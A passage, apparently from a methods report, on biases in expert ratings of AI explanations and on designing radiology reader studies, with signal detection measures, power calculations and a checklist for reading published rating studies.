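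The evidence that people prefer their own style of reasoning is weaker for experts. When the dermatologists and the AI agreed on a diagnosis, the overlap between their reasons had almost no relation to trust. Medical experts in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025) mostly said they would not use explanations like the AI's with a colleague. If experts do have this preference, it would have lowered their ratings in that study.

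To control for this bias, researchers can record each expert's diagnosis and reasons before showing the AI's, then report ratings separately for cases where the expert and the AI agree and cases where they disagree. They also need cases where the AI contradicts the expert and is right, which the hiring experiment lacked.

### Explanations without content

In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer and colleagues asked people at a library photocopier to let a researcher go ahead of them to make a few copies. 60% agreed when she gave no reason, 94% when she said she was in a rush, and 93% when she said she had to make copies, which was not a reason to go first.

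Explanations of this kind are called placebic, after the placebo in medicine. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested them on 30 people with IT backgrounds, who used a simulated app to plan meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight. One placebic explanation was that the app needed her details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The real explanation mentioned calories and nutritional values. The app recommended a salad for lunch, although the mother disliked salad.

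| Explanation | Agreed that they trust the algorithm and its recommendations | Chose the salad |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Placebic | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Real | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The difference in trust between no explanation and a placebic one is unlikely to be due to chance, even with ten people per group. However, one of the placebic explanations also made a claim about quality, telling users that they would get the best result with the recommended meal. Some participants who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother. The experiment may therefore overstate the effect of an explanation that contains no information.

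Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, ran a larger study in which 189 Americans chose the best age for hypothetical people to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. Everyone saw the correct answer after each of ten practice cases. One group also got a useful explanation, for example that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get higher monthly payments. A second group got an explanation that only restated the answer, saying that claiming at 70 would produce the most benefits in the long run. A third group got no explanation. All three groups then took a test without help.

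The average error on the test was 2.52 years after useful explanations, 3.05 after placebic ones and 2.87 after none. Yet satisfaction with the AI differed by only 0.04 standard deviations between the two groups that received explanations. Their ratings of how much the explanations helped differed by 0.30 standard deviations, but this could be chance (p = .09). Specific questions about help may therefore be better than general questions about satisfaction at distinguishing useful explanations from placebic ones.

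Placebic explanations did not make people more satisfied than no explanation. This is limited evidence against a placebo effect, because the only satisfaction rating all three groups gave was for the practice session, not the AI. People who made smaller errors on the test rated the practice session higher (correlation of −.39 between error and satisfaction). They had seen their results by then, and may have credited the practice for their own success.

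Other studies also suggest that explanations don't always raise ratings. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), adding an explanation never increased reported trust and lowered it for the most accurate system. In the expert evaluation in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants valued the explanations, but their trust questionnaire scores did not rise significantly. Eye-tracking showed that they looked more at the explanation and less at the schedule they were supposed to check.

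The effect of merely having an explanation therefore ranges from large to none. It biases comparisons between an explanation and no explanation, but should roughly cancel when two explanations are compared. Eiband and colleagues recommend placebic explanations as a baseline. In their experiment, eight more people trusted the app with a real explanation than with none, and seven more trusted it with a placebic explanation than with none.

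### Wording and format

Fluent, confident prose can make an explanation seem better founded than it is. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) compared written explanations with heat maps in a large simulation of clinical decision support that included clinicians. The written explanations led to severe over-reliance, though they could help when combined with heat maps.

Numbers can also impress people. Ehsan and Riedl (2021), in *Explainability Pitfalls*, discuss an experiment with three robots that behaved identically but explained themselves differently. One displayed only the values its software gave to each possible action, as unlabelled numbers. Participants took the numbers as a sign of intelligence even when they could not understand them.

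The effect of length on ratings is less predictable. A longer explanation may seem more thorough, but in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), full explanations lowered trust compared with no explanation. The researchers suspect that the full explanations were too long or complex.

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (August 2025) compared several explanation formats. Their analysis covers 283 people recruited online, who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants first decided alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. The AI was right in 11 of 15 cases. Depending on the group, participants saw either no explanation or the importance of each factor, shown as coloured highlights, a bar chart or text.

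When the AI disagreed with them, participants were more likely to switch to its answer if they had a bar chart or text. Highlights had no clear effect. (The groups with charts and text took part in a later round with a different AI model, so the comparison between those two formats is safer than the comparison with no explanation.)

Many participants can't have read the explanations closely, because in 45% of cases they spent less than five seconds on them. The researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation telling readers to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of those who saw it did not follow it. The AI had agreed with all of them on that case, so they had little reason to read on. A rating given after so brief a look depends heavily on how the explanation looks.

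These biases favour one explanation over another, and they don't cancel when the same expert rates both. Researchers who want to compare content should put all explanations into the same format, with similar length and tone. To measure how much wording matters, they can keep the content fixed and vary the wording at random.

### Domain expertise and experience with AI

The effect of an explanation's format depends on the reader's experience with AI. Spillner and colleagues compared participants with and without AI experience in cases where the participant had been right and the AI was wrong. Written explanations misled participants without AI experience 73.3% of the time and those with it 36.9% of the time. Bar charts misled participants with AI experience most often, at 59.0%.

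Experience didn't consistently make people better at spotting the AI's errors. With bar charts, experienced participants switched to the AI's answer 53.0% of the time when it was right, slightly less often than when it was wrong. They were better at telling right answers from wrong ones with text, where they switched 51.1% of the time when the AI was right. Text persuaded inexperienced participants almost regardless of whether it was correct, and they switched 76.7% of the time when the AI was right.

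The split by correct and incorrect advice is only descriptive, and each percentage comes from a small part of the sample. A separate statistical model supports the finding that text was less persuasive for people with AI experience, but it combines correct and incorrect advice. The experiment also measured decisions rather than ratings. None of the participants were experts in student support, so the results don't show how domain experts would respond.

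Domain expertise is knowledge of the task, such as reading heart traces, while AI experience is knowledge of the tool. A rater can have either without the other. An experienced cardiologist, for example, may never have used an AI system. Domain expertise helps raters check whether the stated findings are true, while AI experience might help them recognize that a fluent text can be wrong or a precise number meaningless.

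AI experience doesn't always help in this way. In the robot experiment, people with an AI background associated numbers with logical thinking and expected to be able to use them later, even though they couldn't make sense of them at the time. People without that background thought the robot must be intelligent because they couldn't understand it. Both groups overrated the numbers, but a short lesson on what the numbers meant would address only the second group's reason for doing so.

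Among the 44 cardiologists, the less expert residents rated the explanations higher than the specialists did. The difference was large enough that in about three out of four random pairs of a resident and a specialist, the resident's average rating would be higher. The two groups started with similar trust in AI, but trust rose reliably only among the residents, who ended with more trust than the specialists.

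Cabitza and colleagues suggest that residents gave higher ratings because they may have learned more from the explanations or may have been more used to AI. The first reason concerns domain expertise and the second AI experience, but the researchers compared the cardiologists only by seniority and diagnostic accuracy, so the study does not show which is right. If the residents did learn more, their higher ratings accurately reflected how useful the explanations were to them and were not a bias.

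Other studies find differences by seniority. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of clinical studies, found that more experienced clinicians generally trusted AI less than junior ones. This makes sense at the group level, since junior clinicians have more to gain from advice, but individual clinicians often could not tell right recommendations from wrong ones. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites an experiment by Xu and colleagues on skin diagnoses, in which explanations made laypeople more likely to follow wrong advice, while experienced primary care physicians resisted it better.

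Researchers should therefore ask about both kinds of experience and, if possible, recruit people with every combination. A panel of senior doctors who volunteer because they like AI differs from the staff of a typical hospital ward in both respects. If experts respond to format as Spillner's participants did, such a panel might see through a misleading text that would persuade most of their colleagues, yet still approve it for everyone.

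## Study designs that separate trust from correctness

Radiology already has a standard way to test whether software improves decisions, called a reader study. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* defines it as a study in which radiologists or other specialists interpret medical images for a set task, such as a diagnosis. According to *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires studies with multiple readers and multiple cases before new imaging products go on sale. These studies are built to measure accuracy, but they would need only a few additions to also measure trust, as surveys like the one with 12 cardiologists do.

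### A model study

Suppose a hospital group wants to know whether an AI's explanations help radiologists recognise a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray, and whether trust ratings would have led to the same conclusion. It recruits 24 radiologists and selects 90 X-rays, half of which show a collapsed lung.

The correct answers should come from something more reliable than the X-ray itself, so the researchers choose patients who also had a CT scan the same day. The usual substitute is a vote among experts, which is less reliable when the experts disagree. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied X-rays of dogs and counted a finding as present if at least half of 10 to 13 veterinary radiologists had reported it. Those radiologists agreed only weakly (a kappa of .44), so some of the "errors" in the study may have been reasonable readings.

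The researchers divide the X-rays into three sets of 30. Each radiologist reads one set in each of three conditions:

| Condition | What the radiologist sees | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | X-ray | – | – |
| AI alone | X-ray and the AI's yes or no | 20 | 10 |
| AI with explanation | The same, plus a heat map | 20 | 10 |

The sets rotate, so every X-ray appears in every condition for a third of the radiologists. Comparing the first two conditions gives the effect of the AI's answer, and comparing the last two gives the effect of the explanation. The AI-alone condition is also useful for checking other results. Chanda and colleagues used theirs to check the slight correlation between dermatologists' trust and the overlap in reasons. The correlation disappeared (−.05) when they used trust ratings from the round without explanations, where the overlap could not have influenced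 anyone.

The ten wrong answers in each AI condition are five missed collapses and five false alarms. Without wrong advice, a study cannot distinguish an explanation that makes radiologists more discerning from one that makes them accept everything. Such a study would also make some good explanations look bad. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* cites two studies in which explanations of incorrect advice lowered clinicians' trust, as good explanations should. To compare heat maps with written rationales, the hospital would need to test each format with both right and wrong advice. The researchers should also record whether each explanation is correct, because *Fool Me Once?* found that explanations hurt performance when their correctness didn't match that of the advice, for example when right advice came with an inaccurate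 explanation.

After giving each final answer in the AI conditions, the radiologist rates from 0 to 100 how much she trusts the AI's answer for that X-ray. At the end of each AI condition, she fills in the Jian scale, which the researchers score separately for trust and distrust. The researchers can use the case ratings to check whether she trusts the AI's answers more when they are correct. The questionnaire gives the kind of overall score that most published studies report.

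Every radiologist sees the X-rays in a different random order. The three conditions can come in six orders, with four radiologists assigned to each. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* notes that lost trust in automation is hard to restore, so a fixed order could put one condition at a lasting disadvantage.

The radiologists don't learn which answers were right until the study ends, and nobody tells them how often the AI is wrong or how many patients have a collapsed lung. In *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening*, readers knew that the cases included more cancers than usual, but not how many more. Instructions can also raise or lower trust. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, the researchers first showed the nine readers five correct AI findings, partly to build trust in the tool. That suits a study of what happens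 when people trust an AI too much, but it would distort an estimate of how much they normally trust it.

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022), 286 online participants answered questions about short stories with a virtual agent's help, and saw the correct answer and their running score after every question. Their trust scores on the Jian scale, collected at the end, correlated with accuracy at about .15. But participants knew how well they had done, and some may have trusted the agent more because they had done well. The instructions also said that a different agent gave each answer, so it isn't clear which agent the trust score describes. The questions came in a fixed order, with the agent's errors always in the same places. This gave everyone the same experience before the final questionnaire, but it means the effect of an error can't be separated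 from the effect of its position.

Before recruiting anyone, the researchers publish a plan that states the main comparisons, the number of radiologists, the rules for excluding data and the analysis. With two measures of trust and five of decisions, they could test ten correlations. If no real correlations existed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Researchers can still explore the data afterwards if they label the results as exploratory. Fogliato and colleagues, for example, found that the AI influenced radiologists less on findings that needed urgent care, and they state that they thought of this analysis only after seeing other results.

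### Answering before seeing the advice

In the model study, radiologists in the AI conditions first answer alone, then see the AI's answer and can change their own. This two-step design, the usual one in the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, shows who changed their mind and in which direction. In the no-AI condition, radiologists also answer twice, with a second look at the X-ray in between. Otherwise the researchers might credit the AI with corrections that a second look alone would have produced. The no-AI condition can also show whether radiologists put less effort into their first answers when they know help is coming.

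The drawback is that committing to an answer before seeing the AI's advice may change how people treat it. Fogliato and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays. Eleven saw the AI's assessment from the start, and eight saw it only after recording their own. When the AI flagged a finding, those who saw its assessment from the start reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who committed first.

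Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's advice made the radiologists less reliant on it but no better at distinguishing correct advice from incorrect advice. On the findings with the most reliable reference answers, they were right 94% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 96% for the other group, and 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62%. They also rated the AI as less useful, although both groups used the same AI. Usefulness ratings therefore depend partly on when the advice appears.

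The groups were small, and the researchers had estimated only about a 60% chance of detecting a one-point difference in agreement. They also deliberately picked X-rays on which experts disagreed, which leaves more room for advice to have an effect.

*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, March 2026) found a different pattern in laypeople. Its 298 participants predicted which university students would drop out, the same task as in the group's earlier work on explanation formats. The AI was wrong on 4 of the 15 students. About half of the participants saw its suggestion immediately, and the others made their own prediction first. Those who predicted first followed wrong suggestions more often (p = .001). Their odds of doing so were about 58% higher, which would raise a rate of 40%, for example, to 51%. An earlier experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had suggested instead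 that predicting first reduces over-reliance.

That result is less clear than the p-value suggests, because the researchers counted every final answer that matched a wrong suggestion as over-reliance, even when the participant had already made the same mistake alone. Every participant also saw the same four wrong suggestions, so the effect could be specific to the four students those suggestions were about. The result is still good evidence against assuming that a two-step design protects people from bad advice.

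The same experiment compared reported trust with behaviour. Trust scores correlated at .25 both with how often participants agreed with the AI and with how often they switched to its answer after disagreeing. The two behavioural measures correlated at .70 with each other. Spillner and colleagues conclude that reported trust and reliance are related but distinct, and that researchers should measure both. Noise probably explains part of the low correlation between trust and switching, since a typical participant would have disagreed with the AI on only about six students. But if the reliability were .8 for the trust scale and .5 for the switch rate, the true correlation would be only about .40.

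The workflow also changed how explanations affected trust. Among people who answered before seeing the AI's suggestion, average trust was 3.34 out of 5 with explanations and 3.20 without. Among those who saw the suggestion immediately, it was 3.09 with explanations and 3.25 without. An explanation that raises trust in a two-step study could therefore lower it in a hospital that displays the AI's answer straight away.

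Spillner and colleagues recommend testing a system in the workflow its users will have. If the hospital plans to show the AI's answer from the start, the model study should include a second group of radiologists who see it that way. Researchers cannot tell which of these radiologists changed their minds, but they can estimate the average effect. If radiologists are right on 75% of the X-rays with wrong AI advice when they work without the AI, and on 55% when they work with it, the wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 20 percentage points.

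Another practical problem with the two-step design is that experts may rarely revise their answers. The veterinary radiologists changed their answer in only 5% of the cases where they disagreed with the AI, compared with 35% for the laypeople in the dropout experiment. At that 5% rate, a radiologist who disagrees with the AI on 12 X-rays per condition changes, on average, less than one answer per condition.

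### The same experts or different ones

Each radiologist in the model study works in all three conditions. A study can instead assign different people to each condition, as in the medical experiment in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, where radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Those who saw the AI's output with an explanation averaged 83.8% accuracy, compared with 79.1% for those who saw it without one, a difference of 4.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). Both groups detected 90.4% of the diseased cases, so the gain seems to have come from fewer false alarms.

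Having the same radiologists work in both conditions gives more precise results than using separate groups, because differences in skill between radiologists cancel out. Suppose radiologists' accuracy has a standard deviation of 8 points, and their scores in the two conditions correlate at .7. With 12 radiologists in each of two groups, the margin of error for the difference between conditions is about 6 points. If all 24 work in both conditions, it is about 2.5 points.

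However, people who read the same X-ray twice may remember it, so researchers usually leave at least a month between readings. In the lung cancer study, six readers interpreted half of the cases with AI and half without, then switched the halves a month later. In the model study, each radiologist reads each X-ray only once, which avoids the problem. This works only because the sets of X-rays rotate, which the recordings in Kraft and colleagues' study of sleep specialists did not.

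Neither remedy stops radiologists from learning from the explanations. If the heat maps teach a radiologist to check the top of the lung, she will probably keep doing so after they are gone, which makes the explanations look less useful than they were. Researchers can check for this by comparing radiologists who started with explanations to those who started without them. If the results differ a lot, the safest comparison uses only the first condition each person saw, though this leaves a much smaller sample.

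### Real AI, simulated AI and extra errors

Researchers who simulate the AI can choose exactly when it is wrong and match its accuracy to that of the participants. Spillner and colleagues simulated theirs because real models easily exceeded 95% accuracy on the dropout task, while people in a trial run reached about 70%. Participants would therefore have done well by always accepting a real model's advice.

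But simulated mistakes can be unrealistic. The researchers in the dropout experiment picked the AI's errors at random, and acknowledge that their explanations could not reveal systematic weaknesses in a model. Real systems often fail on cases that are also hard for people. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets from medicine and other fields. When one person disagreed with correct AI advice, a second person who hadn't seen the advice sided with the AI 71% of the time. When the advice was wrong, the second person sided against it only 47% of the time. Errors placed at random would probably be easier to catch, so a simulated AI can make experts look better at resisting bad advice than they are.

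The model study therefore uses a real AI and real heat maps. If the AI is right on 90% of X-rays, the researchers need to run it on about 300 to find 30 mistakes. They then include all the mistakes and a selection of the correct answers.

This gives the radiologists an AI that is wrong a third of the time, far more often than in practice. Studies commonly raise the error rate in this way. *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reanalysed an experiment in which the AI was wrong on half of the loan applications, although the underlying model was 83% accurate. Silva and colleagues kept their agent right about 70% of the time, because earlier work suggested that people may ignore a less accurate one.

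Extra errors can reverse the result of a comparison. Suppose the radiologists' final answers match the AI's as follows:

| Condition | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Accuracy if the AI is right on 67% | Accuracy if the AI is right on 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 80% | 30% | 77% | 79% |
| AI with explanation | 90% | 60% | 73% | 85% |

The explanation makes radiologists less accurate in the study, but it would make them more accurate in the hospital, where wrong advice is rare, provided they behaved the same way. Their accuracy would be the same with and without the explanation if the AI were right 75% of the time. Researchers should therefore report results for right and wrong advice separately, so that readers can calculate the effect using their own system's error rate.

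This reweighting assumes that radiologists behave the same way whatever the error rate, which is doubtful. Radiologists who keep catching mistakes will probably become more suspicious, so the study may underestimate how often they would accept a mistake when mistakes are rare. Researchers could test this by giving some radiologists a set with fewer errors and comparing how the two groups respond to the wrong advice that appears in both sets.

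### Ratings that change behaviour

A radiologist who has to rate her trust after every X-ray may start to examine the AI's answers more carefully than she would at work. Thinking aloud could have an even stronger effect, which may be why people who thought aloud in the food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues mostly preferred a different explanation from those who judged silently. However, the two groups also differed in size and setting.

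Asking for the rating after the final answer prevents it from influencing that answer, though it may still affect the next one. It also lets the decision influence the rating, because somebody who has just accepted the AI's answer will want to seem consistent. Researchers can test whether ratings affect later answers by having a random half of the radiologists skip the case ratings. If the two halves accept correct advice at similar rates, and incorrect advice at similar rates, the ratings probably did little harm. Having people think aloud can show why they accept an explanation, but is best done in a separate session.

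### Acceptance and discrimination

In the example above, the explanation made radiologists follow both correct and incorrect advice more often. Signal detection theory separates how readily people accept advice from how well they tell correct advice from incorrect, either of which could have changed. Berger and colleagues treat following correct advice as a hit and following incorrect advice as a false alarm.

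The theory assumes that each piece of advice seems more or less convincing to the radiologist. Right advice is more convincing on average, but the two kinds overlap. She accepts anything above a certain threshold. Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) stresses that it is separate from the threshold, whose position gives the response bias, c. The formulas are

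d′ = z(share of right advice followed) − z(share of wrong advice followed)

c = −½ × [z(share of right advice followed) + z(share of wrong advice followed)],

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is 1.28. A negative c means that people tend to accept advice, and a positive c that they tend to reject it.

| Condition | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone (80% and 30%) | 0.84 + 0.52 = 1.37 | −0.16 |
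| AI with explanation (90% and 60%) | 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03 | −0.77 |

The explanation made radiologists accept the AI's advice more often and made them worse at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. Their average trust rating would probably have risen too, and researchers who measured only that rating would have judged the explanation a success.

A radiologist could get a d′ of 1.03 without looking at the AI's advice. If she reads 70% of the X-rays correctly on her own, her answers will match 70% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice, which gives a d′ of 1.05. The no-AI condition provides this baseline. Researchers can also calculate d′ from only the cases where the AI contradicted the expert's first answer. For the cardiologist with 100 heartbeats, this gives about 0.60 with explanation A and 1.22 with explanation B.

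When people disagreed with the AI in the data Berger and colleagues used, they adopted its answer on average 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. These averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, so people were not very good at telling which advice to take and were reluctant to take advice. In the four datasets that tested explanations, the researchers found no consistent improvement in discrimination.

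The formula gives no finite value when somebody follows all or none of the advice, because z(100%) and z(0%) are infinite. A standard correction, used in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), adds 0.5 to the number of answers accepted and 1 to the number shown. A radiologist who accepts none of four wrong answers then gets a rate of 0.5/5, or 10%, and one who accepts none of 40 gets 1.2%. The second will have a d′ almost one unit higher, even if the two are equally good at rejecting wrong advice. Comparing d′ between studies with very different numbers of AI errors is therefore unwise.

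Researchers can also compare trust ratings for right and wrong advice. Suppose average trust is 70 for right advice and 60 for wrong advice with the AI alone, and 78 and 74 with the explanation. Trust has risen, but the gap has shrunk from 10 points to 4. Researchers should also report the gap for only the cases where the AI and the radiologist disagree, since radiologists may simply trust the AI whenever it agrees with them.

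### Differences between experts and between cases

The model study produces 720 final answers per condition, but they are not 720 independent pieces of evidence. Some radiologists are better than others, and some X-rays are harder. A mixed-effects model takes this into account:

log-odds of a right answer = average for the condition and type of advice + radiologist's deviation + X-ray's deviation.

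The deviations let the researchers generalise to other radiologists and other X-rays. The model should also allow the effect of the explanation to vary between radiologists and between X-rays. A heat map may help some radiologists and distract others, and it may make the AI's mistakes easier to notice on some X-rays and harder on others.

Published analyses often include only some of these terms. Cau and Spano allowed for differences between participants but not between cases, so their results strictly apply only to the loan and job applications they used. Spillner and colleagues allowed for both, but they assumed that answering first had the same effect on every student case. Their study included only four wrong suggestions, so this assumption matters a lot.

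### How much a study can detect

Cases of wrong advice are the scarcest data in these studies. The table gives the smallest difference between two conditions in how often people follow wrong advice that a study would detect 80% of the time, assuming people follow about 30% of it in one condition.

| Radiologists | Wrong advice per radiologist and condition | Answers per condition | Smallest detectable difference |
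|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 24 | 37 points |
| 12 | 5 | 60 | 24 points |
| 24 | 10 | 240 | 12 points |
| 48 | 10 | 480 | 9 points |

These figures are optimistic because they treat all answers as independent and count every piece of wrong advice, even when the radiologist's first answer was already wrong. If the radiologists' first answers are right on only six of the ten wrong-advice X-rays, the model study has 144 useful answers per condition instead of 240, and the smallest detectable difference rises to about 16 points.

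Many real studies are near the top of the table. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, a review of radiology research, found that the median study had six readers and 69% had fewer than ten. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, 20 radiologists assessed seven CT scans each, and ten of the radiologists saw explanations. If an AI were wrong on two of the seven scans, each group of ten would make only 20 assessments with wrong advice.

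Adding radiologists cannot make up for having too few cases. Suppose an explanation's effect on over-reliance varies between X-rays with a standard deviation of 20 points. With four X-rays on which the AI gives wrong advice, the margin of error for the average effect is at least 20 points, even with a thousand radiologists. With 30 such X-rays, it is about 7 points. Studies with many cases still need several readers. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, which had 17 readers and 500 cases, cites advice to use at least four readers, and preferably more, to generalise to other readers and cases.

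Even a large sample can leave little data for analyzing subgroups. Cau and Spano had 242 participants, but their analysis of incorrect, low-confidence AI advice included only 133 decisions. They found that explanations of individual predictions affected over-reliance differently in people who enjoy effortful thinking and people who don't (p = .041). The estimated odds ratio for this difference was 5.2, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.1 to 25, so the difference could be very large or almost zero.

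Discrimination is harder to measure than acceptance. In the earlier example, the explanation lowered d′ from 1.37 to 1.03 and moved c from −0.16 to −0.77. Even if all radiologists were equally skilled, the model study would detect the change in c almost every time but the change in d′ only about 60% of the time. Small studies are therefore much more likely to show that an explanation makes people accept more advice than to show whether it makes them better at choosing which advice to accept.

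### What to check in a published rating study

- Did the experts make real decisions, and did the researchers compare these with answers known from another source?
- Did anyone see the AI's output without the explanation?
- How many different cases had wrong advice, and does the paper report them separately from cases with right advice?
- Did the experts answer before seeing the AI's output, and would they do so at work?
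- Did the order of cases and conditions vary, and did every condition use the same cases?
- Could the experts tell how well they or the AI were doing before they rated their trust?
- Are there trust ratings for individual cases, or only one score at the end?
- Was the AI real, and how does its error rate in the study compare with practice?
- Does the analysis allow for differences between experts and between cases?
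- Did the researchers publish their main comparison in advance?

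## When ratings are used to approve, choose or train systems

A hospital may buy a tool because its doctors trust it, a design team may keep the explanation that experts rate highest, and an AI company may train a model to write answers that people approve of. The ratings influence which systems people use, so a bias in the ratings can become a fault in the system.

### The case for ratings

Even an accurate tool doesn't help if nobody uses it. Experts also notice faults that accuracy figures don't show. A questionnaire for a dozen specialists costs much less than a reader study, so a design team can run one early, while the system is still easy to change.

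The first of these arguments assumes that ratings predict use. In *Physicians' intentions and use of three patient decision aids*, Graham, Logan and colleagues (2007) asked 263 Canadian physicians about guides, none involving AI, that help patients choose a treatment. Of these physicians, 86% thought the guide they reviewed was well developed and 81% were comfortable offering it to patients, but only 54% (141) said they were likely to use it within three months. The researchers later reached 99 of those 141, and 32 had used it. If none of the 42 they did not reach had used it, then 23% of the 141 had.

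Physicians were more likely to intend to use a guide if they felt comfortable offering it, saw a need for it and thought it would fit into their practice. Their ratings of its content and its value for patients did not reliably predict whether they intended to use it. The researchers followed up only the physicians who intended to use a guide, and found that they used it less than they had intended. This does not show that intentions are uninformative, because physicians who did not intend to use a guide may have used it even less.

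*Usability and Usefulness of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support Software* (Herter, Khuc and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI tool that helps Dutch general practices treat urinary tract infections. Only 67 of the 263 staff with access answered a survey about the tool, and they were probably keener on it than the rest. Of those who answered, 67% said they trusted its output and 73% said they understood how it reached its predictions. Usage logs showed that 58% of all staff with access had used it at least once. The researchers could link each person's answers to their usage but reported only descriptive statistics, so it isn't clear whether people who trusted the tool more used it more.

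Users may know little about a tool's benefits. In the same survey, two-thirds were unsure whether the tool improved patient outcomes, although a companion study had linked it to a significant improvement in treatment success.

There is little other evidence on use. *The Impact of Digitalization on European General Practice*, a systematic review, includes seven studies of AI or decision support. General practitioners rated usefulness highly in six of them, but their intention to use the systems was neutral in six and negative in one. *Predictors of Health Care Practitioners’ Intention to Use AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a meta-analysis, notes some evidence that intention predicts actual use, but describes the question as under-researched.

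*Attitudes, perceptions, and factors influencing the adoption of artificial intelligence* surveyed Saudi health professionals and found that 71.6% intended to use AI and 51.2% had already used it. The paper attributes the gap mainly to a lack of resources and institutional support. But the gap doesn't measure how many people failed to act on their intentions, because it compares planned future use with past use.

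A hospital that wants to know whether staff will use a tool would therefore learn more from a month's trial with usage logs than from a trust questionnaire.

The argument that experts notice hidden faults has better support. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic while they tried a model that predicts which of four treatments suits a new patient. The psychologists were willing to rely on it for a first screening if it had safety measures such as a warning about suicide risk. They also wanted it to use patients' written answers as well as questionnaire scores, and they asked for continuing evaluation results. Measuring how often the model picks the right treatment would not reveal a missing suicide-risk warning.

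But the psychologists raised these points in interviews. If they had only rated their trust from 1 to 5, the developers would not have known what to fix. The records were also synthetic, so the psychologists could not see how the model fails on real patients. The interviews are a good reason to ask experts for comments, but they give less support for averaging experts' scores.

Ratings cost little to collect, which is a good reason to use them in early design. A team doesn't need a clinical trial to find out that a chart is illegible. But the low cost also lets a team collect ratings repeatedly and keep the highest-rated version each time.

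### Choosing the top-rated version

Suppose an explanation's rating is the sum of its soundness and its persuasiveness. Soundness is how well it helps experts tell right advice from wrong, and persuasiveness is everything else that raises ratings, such as fluent wording. In this invented example, a team writes ten versions of an explanation. Soundness and persuasiveness each have a standard deviation of 1 point across the versions and are unrelated.

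The highest of ten random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the standard deviations of soundness and persuasiveness are σₛ and σₚ, choosing the top-rated version is expected to raise soundness by

1.54 × σₛ² / √(σₛ² + σₚ²).

In the first round, this is 1.09 points, and persuasiveness rises by the same amount. The ratings have helped the team find a sounder explanation.

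The team then writes ten variations on the winner. The team has already fixed the obvious errors, so the variations differ by only 0.2 points in soundness, but they still differ by 1 point in persuasiveness because of changes in wording and layout.

| | Gain in rating | Gain in soundness | Gain in persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Each later round | 1.57 | 0.06 | 1.51 |

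After five later rounds, the rating has risen by about 10 points in total, of which soundness contributed 1.4. Soundness could even fall if the more persuasive versions tend to be less sound, perhaps because they leave out doubts. With a correlation of −.5 between persuasiveness and soundness, each later round lowers soundness by 0.10 points while the rating rises by 1.41.

A larger panel would not solve this, because it only reduces random error in the ratings. A fixed pass mark for approval has the same weakness if the developer can keep revising and resubmitting.

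Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes the same danger for language models, whether developers retrain the model, select among its outputs or revise its instructions. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives an example from selection, in which an automatic scorer placed a long, step-by-step answer to a maths question in the top 0.2% of all the answers it scored, although the answer was wrong. Having more answers to choose from makes it more likely that one will be impressive but wrong.

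Expert panels also choose between systems without knowing the right answer. In *SymptomAI* (2026), clinicians ranked three lists of possible diagnoses for each of 517 patients, one from an AI and two from other clinicians. They ranked the AI's list first in over half the cases, compared with a third expected by chance. They didn't know who had written the lists or what the true diagnosis was. This prevented favouritism and hindsight, but it also means the rankings reflect which list the clinicians found most convincing. Checking the lists' accuracy still requires comparing them with the true diagnoses.

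When a hospital uses ratings to decide whether to adopt an AI system, the result can depend on which doctors it asks. In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025), eye doctors compared case write-ups by AMIE, a medical AI system, with those of the doctors who had published the cases. Residents preferred the AI's version in 67% of comparisons, fellows in 55% and consultants in 36%. The preferences alone do not show which group is right.

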